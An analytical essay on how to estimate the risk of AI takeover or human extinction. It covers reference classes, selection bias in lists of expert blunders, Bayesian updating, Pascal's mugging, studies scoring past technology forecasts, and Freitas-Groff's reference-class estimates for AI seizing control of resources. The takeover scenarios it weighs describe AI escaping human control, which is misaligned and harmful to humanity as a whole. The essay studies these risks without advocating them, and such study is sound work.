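Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, also accept that how closely past cases match is a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough for its business. Choosing past cases is harder for Greece leaving the euro, which could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. They consider it much harder still for human extinction caused by AI, which forecasters have compared with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control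 of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters rely on judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

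Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to choose between forecasters of rare events. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except that she never gives any event a chance below 1 per cent. She might overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. By their calculation, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster who answered different questions.

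They conclude that governments should not base costly policies on these numbers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the risk is small. A sceptic who accepts their argument can't use the record of failed alarms to assign the danger a low probability. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. This bias may well exist, but nobody can tell how large it is without a trusted estimate for comparison.

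Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class. In December 2021 forecasters on the site gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By February 11 they had reached 70 per cent, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an unusual event, but the forecasters learned the answer within three months and had practised on many other political questions, which nobody can do for human extinction. Hickman's suggestion that we watch who is right about AI over shorter periods is more promising, though someone who predicts AI's abilities well could still misjudge whether people will keep control of it.

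She also argued that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". One of her examples supports this in a way she did not intend, because it contains a mistake that nobody could have spotted if the risk had only been called negligible. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. This person gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But a 1 per cent chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

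### Beliefs about how technology changes

If precedents can't settle the question, people's expectations must come from somewhere else. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace them to general beliefs about history and technology. They use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics make their own long-range forecasts and get different answers, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

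The longest quarrel they describe is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that each technology levels off but a faster one replaces it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks it will follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. It is hard to tell from past growth who is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks like unlimited growth. In the standard version of the curve, something that has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling is still growing 99 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling.

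Both methods have produced wrong predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but it has since passed 90 per cent in the United States.

Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have the harder case to make, because transformationalists must show that intelligence does not have to be biological, that the patterns of history hold over very long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. This is a fair demand of Kurzweil, but someone who fears a takeover has less to prove. A company could build a dangerous AI through a few more years of progress in one field, even if the rest of technology stagnated.

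The dispute is also less philosophical than they suggest. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not outperform humans, but AI's recent mathematical proofs already counter it.

### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

*But AI is Different*, an essay by an unnamed writer, argues that believers in AI takeover protect their claim from any evidence. If a sceptic says that rulers controlled slaves for thousands of years, a believer answers that slaves had human goals and limited power. If the sceptic points to a shortage of computing power, the believer answers that a superintelligence would find a way round it. Whatever the comparison, a believer can imagine a system too powerful for it to apply. The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should trust armchair predictions about an unprecedented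 machine even less.

The best reply is a comment under the essay from an AI agent called Luci. Luci argues that if we know too little to say that AI differs from past cases in the ways that matter, we also know too little to say that it resembles them. We should then be very uncertain, which is a reason for caution, as in the UnHerd essay. This answers anyone who infers from the essay that AI is safe, but it doesn't show that the believers' claim is testable.

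People who hold this view can make it testable by naming in advance a way that AI will differ from earlier machines. One such difference is that AI could help improve itself. We can measure how much AI contributes to AI research, and by late 2026 it was doing a growing share of that work at the leading companies, though the essay asserts that current systems show no sign of improving themselves. Anyone who predicted this difference risked being wrong. The essay's charge is fair against the claim that a superintelligence could get round any obstacle, because nothing we observe could count against that claim as long as no superintelligence exists.

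### Refusing analogies and citing the Wrights

In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that he would mostly decline to reason by analogy. Yet in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) he used Wilbur Wright and Fermi to show what to expect before AI arrives. His defenders could say that he only needed counterexamples, because he was arguing against people who wanted to put off safety work until AI was visibly near. If those people assumed that inventors always get clear warning of a major invention, Wilbur's 1901 remark is enough to refute them, even if flight and AI have little in common.

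This defence works only against a rule broad enough to include aeroplanes. The Wright brothers are not a counterexample to the narrower belief that AI in particular will come with warning because thousands of researchers publish results and test their systems on the same problems. The defence also doesn't cover his "very often", which uses past cases to support a claim about frequency. That claim fails the standard he set for Hanson in 2005, because he had no independent list of inventions to draw his cases from.

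His advice not to wait doesn't depend on the history. In the same essay, he borrows a thought experiment from Russell in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Nobody would put off thinking about it just because thirty years is a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also use aliens, but to argue that nobody should act on a bare prediction that they will land. In Russell's version the astronomers have already seen the ship, and the two sides dispute whether we have comparable evidence about AI.

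A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* makes the point about dates without citing any precedents. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up. If the Wrights had had a one in fifty chance of success each year, "fifty years" would have been the correct estimate in 1901 and in every other year until they flew. Experts can therefore be surprised without having made a mistake. But the argument assumes that success comes by luck, with no visible progress beforehand, and Chanute's praise for the 1901 gliders suggests that this was not quite true even of flight.

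## What lists of chosen cases can prove

The lists have another fault, which would remain even if flight, fusion and famine resembled AI takeover closely enough for a fair comparison. People chose the cases knowing how they had ended. Alexander describes the problem on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics kept citing things people had once feared that turned out to be harmless, most recently coffee, and concluding that AI would be harmless too. He thought they might as well argue that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. Then he remembered liking Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard, which has the same form. People were wrong to call nuclear energy impossible, so people may be wrong to call superintelligence impossible.

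The astronomer Carl Sagan had noticed the same habit among believers in fringe ideas. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, he wrote that they often answer criticism by pointing to geniuses who were once ridiculed. In *Broca's Brain*, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*, he wrote that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown". How much we can learn from ridicule depends on how many of the people ridiculed were geniuses and how many were not.

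### Choosing cases by how they ended

Researchers call this fault selection on the outcome. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the classic warning against it in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She examined a common belief that developing countries grow faster when governments tightly control workers and unions. Scholars based this belief on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly under such control. But they had picked those five for their growth, and had not checked whether slow-growing countries controlled their workers just as tightly.

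Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression of labour and compared the scores with the countries' economic growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across the developing world, they accounted for only 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Choosing to study East Asia had much the same effect as choosing fast-growing economies, though scholars hadn't set out to do that. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 1.0 per cent in Africa. Fame probably has a similar effect in the AI debate. Someone who collects the best-known expert dismissals, regardless of how they turned out, will find mostly blunders, because few people retell how a physicist correctly said that a machine wouldn't work.

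Geddes also warns that a study's conclusion can depend on when its data end. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from figures ending in 1961, after two unusually calm years, that Chile was learning to control inflation. Inflation then returned and had become hyperinflation by the mid-1970s. Lists of unkept promises have the same weakness, since the driverless car seemed to belong on them in 2022 and no longer does.

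### The missing cells

Experts either dismiss a claim or they don't, and it either comes true or it doesn't, so there are four kinds of case.

| | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts dismissed it** | Powered flight; atomic power | Perpetual motion |
| **Experts did not dismiss it** | A supersonic airliner by about 1970 | Supersonic airliners replacing ordinary jets |

Believers in takeover draw their list from the top left cell. Doubters draw theirs mainly from the bottom right, which holds promises and alarms that well-informed people took seriously. Hardly anyone collects the other two kinds of case, which surprise nobody. One kind is things that people called impossible and that were impossible, such as Alexander's example of perpetual motion. The other is things that engineers said they could build and then built.

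Sometimes the word used to define a list determines which cases it includes. CSIS treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics, and says that all of them were mistaken. But people usually call a fear a panic only once they have decided it was groundless, so a list of panics will consist almost entirely of mistaken fears. Alexander answers with tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which did great harm before people worried about them enough. He adds that even the fear of coffee had some basis. Kings and queens thought coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did help to bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

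Alexander says that to get a rate from such lists, sceptics would have to show that needless alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and believers would have to show that mistaken claims of impossibility are more common than correct ones. He suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

### Two hundred bold claims

An invented example shows how badly a single cell can mislead. Suppose people make 200 bold claims about technology and 20 of them come true, so the base rate is 10 per cent. Experts dismiss 12 of the 20 that come true and 162 of the 180 that don't. Promoters, who may back claims that experts dismiss, back 19 of the 20 and 150 of the 180.

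| Claims | Came true | Did not come true | Total | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by experts | 12 | 162 | 174 | 6.9% |
| Not dismissed | 8 | 18 | 26 | 30.8% |
| Backed by promoters | 19 | 150 | 169 | 11.2% |
| Not backed | 1 | 30 | 31 | 3.2% |
| All claims | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10.0% |

A book of chosen cases can be accurate and still mislead readers about what the evidence is worth. Dismissed claims come true only 6.9 per cent of the time, which is below the base rate, so a dismissal is still evidence against a claim. A believer's book about the 12 wrong dismissals would suggest otherwise, and it could truthfully say that experts had rejected most of the inventions that later succeeded. A doubter could write a much longer book about the promoters' 150 failures, which would hide the fact that claims with a promoter come true 11.2 per cent of the time, slightly more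 often than average.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of true claims for which the evidence appears, divided by the same share for false claims. Before anyone comments, the odds that a claim is true are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Experts dismiss 60 per cent of the true claims and 90 per cent of the false ones, so the ratio for a dismissal is two-thirds. Multiplying 1/9 by 2/3 gives odds of 2 to 27, a probability of 2/29, or 6.9 per cent. Promoters back 95 per cent of the true claims and 83.3 per cent of the false ones, so the ratio for their backing is 1.14. This raises the original odds to 0.127 to 1, a probability of 11.2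 per cent.

The book about the 12 wrong dismissals contains only some of the figures needed for this calculation. If experts had dismissed the same 12 successes but only 72 of the failures, 12 of the 84 dismissed claims, or 14.3 per cent, would have come true. A dismissal would then count in a claim's favour, but the book could remain the same.

Geddes made a related mistake herself when testing the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. In nine Latin American countries, she found that only one of eight serious military defeats was followed by a revolution within twenty years, and that two revolutions occurred without a recent defeat. She thought this cast doubt on Skocpol's theory. But in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), Jasjeet Sekhon compared that rate of one in eight with the rate in twenty-year periods without a defeat, which by his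 cautious count was only about one in eighteen. The seven defeats without a revolution refute the claim that defeat always leads to revolution, but Geddes's figures slightly favour the claim that defeat makes revolution more likely. A single revolution after a defeat is very weak evidence, however, and Sekhon leaves open whether the difference is statistically significant.

### Experts who are nearly always right

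A high success rate doesn't make a dismissal informative. In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a security guard who decides that every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be just as accurate. If the experts in the invented example dismissed all 200 claims, they would be right 90 per cent of the time, but their likelihood ratio would be 1, so a claim they dismissed would still have a 10 per cent chance of coming true. A promoter who backed every claim would be equally uninformative, despite never missing a success.

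Alexander thinks such experts also make other people too confident. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that a threat isn't real may consult several experts, hear the same answer from each and become 99.999 per cent sure. If the experts all relied on the rule that threats usually aren't real, the person has learned nothing. Believers can make the same mistake if, for example, they count ten researchers who got their fear of takeover from one book as ten separate reasons to share it.

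### What survives

Jason Seawright notes that other researchers have disputed Geddes's criticism. According to Sekhon, they broadly agree that choosing cases by outcome distorts estimates of how one thing affects the likelihood of another, but they disagree about how much it matters for rules that allow no exceptions.

A single chosen case can refute a rule that allows no exceptions. The aeroplane refutes the rule that whatever experts call impossible is impossible, however the example was found. Doubters can likewise use fusion power to refute the rule that anything physically possible will arrive within a few decades if capable people work on it. Alexander thinks such refutations achieve little, because few people claim to be absolutely certain. He points out that one lottery winner gives nobody else a reason to expect to win.

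Millions of people lose the lottery, but experts can't plausibly have dismissed technologies millions of times. If their dismissals were wrong only once in a million times, five well-documented mistakes would imply about five million dismissals. If experts have made at most 5,000, then on average at least one in every thousand was wrong. The 5,000 is a guess, but several wrong dismissals can still limit anyone's confidence in the next one, even though nobody knows the true error rate. This limit applies to dismissals on average. A dismissal of perpetual motion, which rests on the conservation of energy, deserves much more trust than one that rests on not seeing how something could be done.

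There is a related limit on calculations of risk, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance provided the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The mistake about lithium that made the 1954 hydrogen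 bomb much stronger than expected is an example of such a flaw.

This correction also lowers extremely high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out, so it applies to someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of a takeover. It hardly affects moderate estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so the correction has to be a guess. That is true, but leaving out the correction assumes that the chance is zero, which is a worse guess.

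Geddes thinks studies of chosen cases can also show how something happens and suggest causes for others to test. Newcomb and Harrington, for example, both ruled out one arrangement and drew a conclusion about all of them. A researcher could check a full set of dismissals, right and wrong, to see whether those with this fault turned out wrong more often. That would be more useful for judging today's arguments over AI than collecting another dozen famous blunders.

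### A small chance of an enormous loss

None of this gives a probability of takeover, and more systematic comparisons leave a very wide range. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) found that different ways of choosing and combining past cases put the chance of human extinction from artificial general intelligence by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. For AI control over the resources that people now hold, the estimates ran from 5 to 60 per cent. Such control is closer to takeover than extinction is, although people might hand it over willingly.

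Many believers say that even a few per cent chance of disaster would justify action. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. He therefore places a much heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. Criminal courts place a heavier burden on the prosecution for a similar reason, because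 convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake.

A risk of a few per cent matters because the loss would be so large. A 3 per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths. A sceptic can reject the 3 per cent estimate as badly founded, but shouldn't ignore it merely because it is much less than half.

One objection is that this reasoning would justify any alarm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs the money. If you refuse, he can always threaten something worse. Price accepts that his principle could forbid almost everything if tiny probabilities counted, but he replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

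Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* develops this reply. People who work in AI safety told the blog's author that the chance of human extinction within ten years was 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The author thinks these figures are too high and reluctantly suggests 1 per cent, but points out that this is still an ordinary probability, about the same as the share of Americans in prison. But the author rejects arguments that multiply a one-in-a-sextillion chance by septillions of possible future people, because nobody can reason reliably about so small a chance or tell whether an action would raise or lower it.

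This is a good answer to the mugger, but it depends on where the few per cent comes from. If worried people only had to state a figure, any alarm with confident enough supporters would pass the test. Price recommends listening to experts, but he acknowledges that leading scientists are on both sides. We can't get the missing figure from a list of wrong dismissals, or use a list of failed alarms to show that it is negligible.

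How much the uncertainty matters depends on how much harm a precaution would do. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but cause a million deaths by delaying medical research. With eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it took, on average, only if the risk were above one in 800. Freitas Groff's range runs from well below that to far above it, so the choice of reference class could decide whether the policy was worthwhile. If the delay caused only a thousand deaths, the threshold would be one in 800,000, and the policy would be worthwhile anywhere in his range. The stakes can therefore justify precautions that do little harm even when nobody knows the probability, as when Konopinski checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Someone who wants to halt AI development altogether needs a better reason to think the risk is substantial.

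## How often forecasts and dismissals proved right when someone counted

Some researchers have avoided hand-picking cases by scoring every item on a list of old forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such studies while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasts because they are often too vague to score and seldom state how confident the forecaster was. His conclusion is about right for dismissals but slightly too pessimistic for promises, which several people have counted well enough to give rough rates.

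### Promises with dates

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 had an average grade of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected businesses everywhere to use computers, but they were wrong that people would hibernate for months at a time and that engineers would mine with nuclear explosives.

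Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that they probably were this confident, even about hibernation. Kahn and Wiener also gave a shorter list of less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the main list even likelier. Their score was 45 per cent, so they were badly overconfident. Whether that score is poor is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

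Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, again puts accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

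Kott and Perconti generously counted a forecast as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a prototype that passed its tests, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. By that rule, the manufacturers who promised a supersonic airliner by about 1970 were right, and so was anyone who had promised a flying car by 1956, when American regulators approved Taylor's Aerocar. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available". Their score is a fair measure of whether engineers can build what they say they can, but it doesn't measure whether anyone will want it.

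Fye and colleagues (2013) were much stricter about dates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as correct only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 1980 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1994 and 2006. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

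Fye and colleagues also found that forecast dates were too late as often as too early. This differs from Yudkowsky's examples, which suggest that people expect inventions too late, and from Brooks's, which suggest that they expect them too early. The study may have missed some forecasts that were too early, because an event that hasn't happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast.

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, had reviewed old forecasts for the US defense secretary's office in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other features. People who extrapolated measured trends predicted dates better than people who relied on opinion. Fye and colleagues add that experts did best at predicting whether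 something would happen at all.

### Inventions and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, and experts in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, and the takeover claim is mainly about AI's effects on the world.

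A newer count points the same way. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky (2022) explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. Arb therefore used only their non-fiction. The Wilson Quarterly reports a more favourable count for H. G. Wells, with 60 per cent of the predictions in his 1901 book *Anticipations* rated "extremely accurate", but people still check Wells's predictions partly because of his successes.

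The table gives Arb's results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead, excluding 69 ambiguous ones. The predictions about technology's economic and cultural effects are the total minus those about what it could do.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
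| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

Clarke, who wrote about other people's failures of nerve and imagination, made slightly more wrong forecasts than right ones. In 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

Karnofsky argues that even if today's forecasts of world-changing AI are only as reliable as Asimov's, they deserve far more attention than they get. That is a reasonable reply to people who say nobody can predict anything so far ahead. But a success rate depends on what the forecaster chooses to predict. Heinlein got credit for saying there would be no time travel. Among difficult predictions, Arb found that Heinlein got 1 in 17 right and Asimov got 10 of 21. We can't use either man's average as the probability of a takeover, because neither average measures that.

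The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he scored the predictions of people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave Patrick Dixon 10 per cent for accuracy, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. According to *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post about his work, Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and thinks the record also counts against today's very long-range forecasts.

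Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and did not study their past mistakes. Kurzweil's idea was accelerating growth. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, when in the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years. This is a fair warning to anyone whose case for a fast takeover rests on a single accelerating curve. Luu's account of what good forecasters do is less reliable. He found none on Wikipedia's list, so he chose some from memory, which he admits may have biased the result.

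All these scores depend heavily on the scorer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86 per cent on the same list for which Luu gave him 7 per cent. A reader of Karnofsky's article objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961, twelve years after that prediction. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer used AI models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The models' scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found.

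### The missing count of dismissals

Nobody has counted dismissals as carefully as promises. Kahn and Wiener said that "a responsible opinion" supported each of their innovations, so the hundred that Albright assessed belong in the bottom row of the four-way table, among claims that experts did not dismiss, as do most of the other forecasts. We would need counts for the top row, the claims that experts did dismiss, to know how often they are wrong when they say that something won't happen.

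Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they consider a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. Five of their 81 statements say that something will not happen, such as the use of battery-driven vehicles on the battlefield, but Kott and Perconti don't report a separate score for those five.

They also describe a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. By 2011 thirteen of the eighteen predictions had proved right. Kott and Perconti don't say how many of the five mistakes were dismissals, so anywhere from none to five of the nine dismissals could have been wrong.

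Wise comes closest to a real count. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. If both kinds failed more than half the time, someone who assumed between 1890 and 1940 that "nothing ever happens" would have done no better than an enthusiast. But predicting no change is not quite the same as dismissing an invention. Someone who expected people to keep travelling by horse was wrong even if he had never called cars impossible. The sample may also have been too small to reveal a difference.

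| Study | Promises that came true | Dismissed things that happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | About 45% | Not counted |
| Fye and colleagues | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Not counted separately |
| Kott and Perconti | About 76%, including five dismissals | Not reported separately |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Between 4 and 9 of 9 | Between 0 and 5 of 9 |
| Wise | Probably under half | Perhaps over half, if predicting no change counts as a dismissal |

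Luu gives one dismisser, the economist Bryan Caplan, a score of 100 per cent, because he takes the other side of bad bets people offer him and makes very conservative predictions. This is impressive if Caplan can tell bad bets from good ones. But Luu chose him from memory, and we would also need to know how the bold claims he declined to bet against turned out. Without that, we can't tell from his score whether he differs from Alexander's security guard, who is nearly always right because robbers are rare.

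### How often technology jumps

A fast takeover depends on AI suddenly leaping ahead of its past trend, so it helps to know how often other technologies have done so. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2015 and last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. It measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

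Twelve of the 38 trends contained a jump equal to more than a century's progress that clearly broke from an established pattern. Ten events caused these jumps, and only 1.4 per cent of new data points in a typical trend were jumps of this kind. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a shorter summary, adds five events that caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years.

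Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress, but they did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The first bomb test came more than six years after the discovery of fission, yet someone who tracked only the power of explosives would have seen almost no change until the day of the test.

Whether flight advanced in sudden jumps depends on what is measured. Between 1903 and 1976, airspeed records contained only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump by a British jet in 1956. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a 351-year jump in the speed at which anyone could carry a weapon across the ocean. The jump was this large because the aeroplane was replacing ships, even though it was not exceptionally fast for an aeroplane. The 1919 flight is a better precedent for believers than the Wrights' first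 flight, because AI could likewise improve steadily by its own standards and still cause a sudden change when it first became good enough to replace people at an important task.

The size of a jump also depends on the past trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating. AI Impacts' study shows that very large jumps happen but are uncommon. It can't show how likely one is for AI, and it did not test whether the owner of a technology that jumped could use it to take control of anything.

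### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

In his 2023 paper *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from AI directly. He collected dozens of past comparisons in six groups and examined how often something like human extinction followed and what share of resources the newcomer came to control. The table gives his figures for the first fifty years, with weighted averages in brackets.

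| Reference class | Extinction | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| New species with greater abilities | 0–67% (6.7%) | Almost 0–50% (6.0%) |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0–0.056% (0.005%) | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 4.7–50% (20%) |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–17.8% (13.7%) |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.10% (0.07%) | 34–69% (30.5%) |
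| Serious defects in products | Almost 0–58.5% (2.3%) | Not estimated |

He uses these comparisons to set ranges of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070 and 5 to 60 per cent for AI control of resources. He calls the exercise rough, and it contains at least one error. The average of 30.5 per cent for AI's future share of the economy is lower than every figure it is supposed to average.

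The highest extinction figures come from what humans did to other animals. About half the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after people arrived, as did 67 per cent of the genera, the groups to which those species belong. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaged over all eight, the 50 per cent figure for species falls to 6.25 per cent, and over the 450 or so species of primate it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Which figure to use depends on whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or an average ape. People who fear a takeover would say it would be like a human, since they expect it to be much more capable than anything around it.

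Freitas-Groff finds a possible parallel with fast takeover in the same record. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna died out, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia, where many of these animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors. Sudden arrival seems to have been much more dangerous, though hunters on foot still took many generations to spread across a continent.

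The overall estimate also depends on how the classes are averaged. If one estimate is 10 per cent and another is 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 1 per cent. Freitas-Groff's overall estimate of the chance of extinction over fifty years is 3.75 per cent with the ordinary average and 0.03 per cent with a form of the geometric mean. The ordinary average gives much more weight to the few classes with high estimates.

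The estimates of control are higher, averaging between 16 and 26 per cent, but they don't measure takeover. One is the share of work that machines might automate, but a company that automates its warehouse still decides what the warehouse does. Another is the share of assets that governments and companies hold, much of which people gave them willingly. Freitas-Groff says AI could come to control a great deal in ways that increase human potential. He puts the risk of permanent disempowerment, which would include most takeovers, somewhere between his figures for extinction and control.

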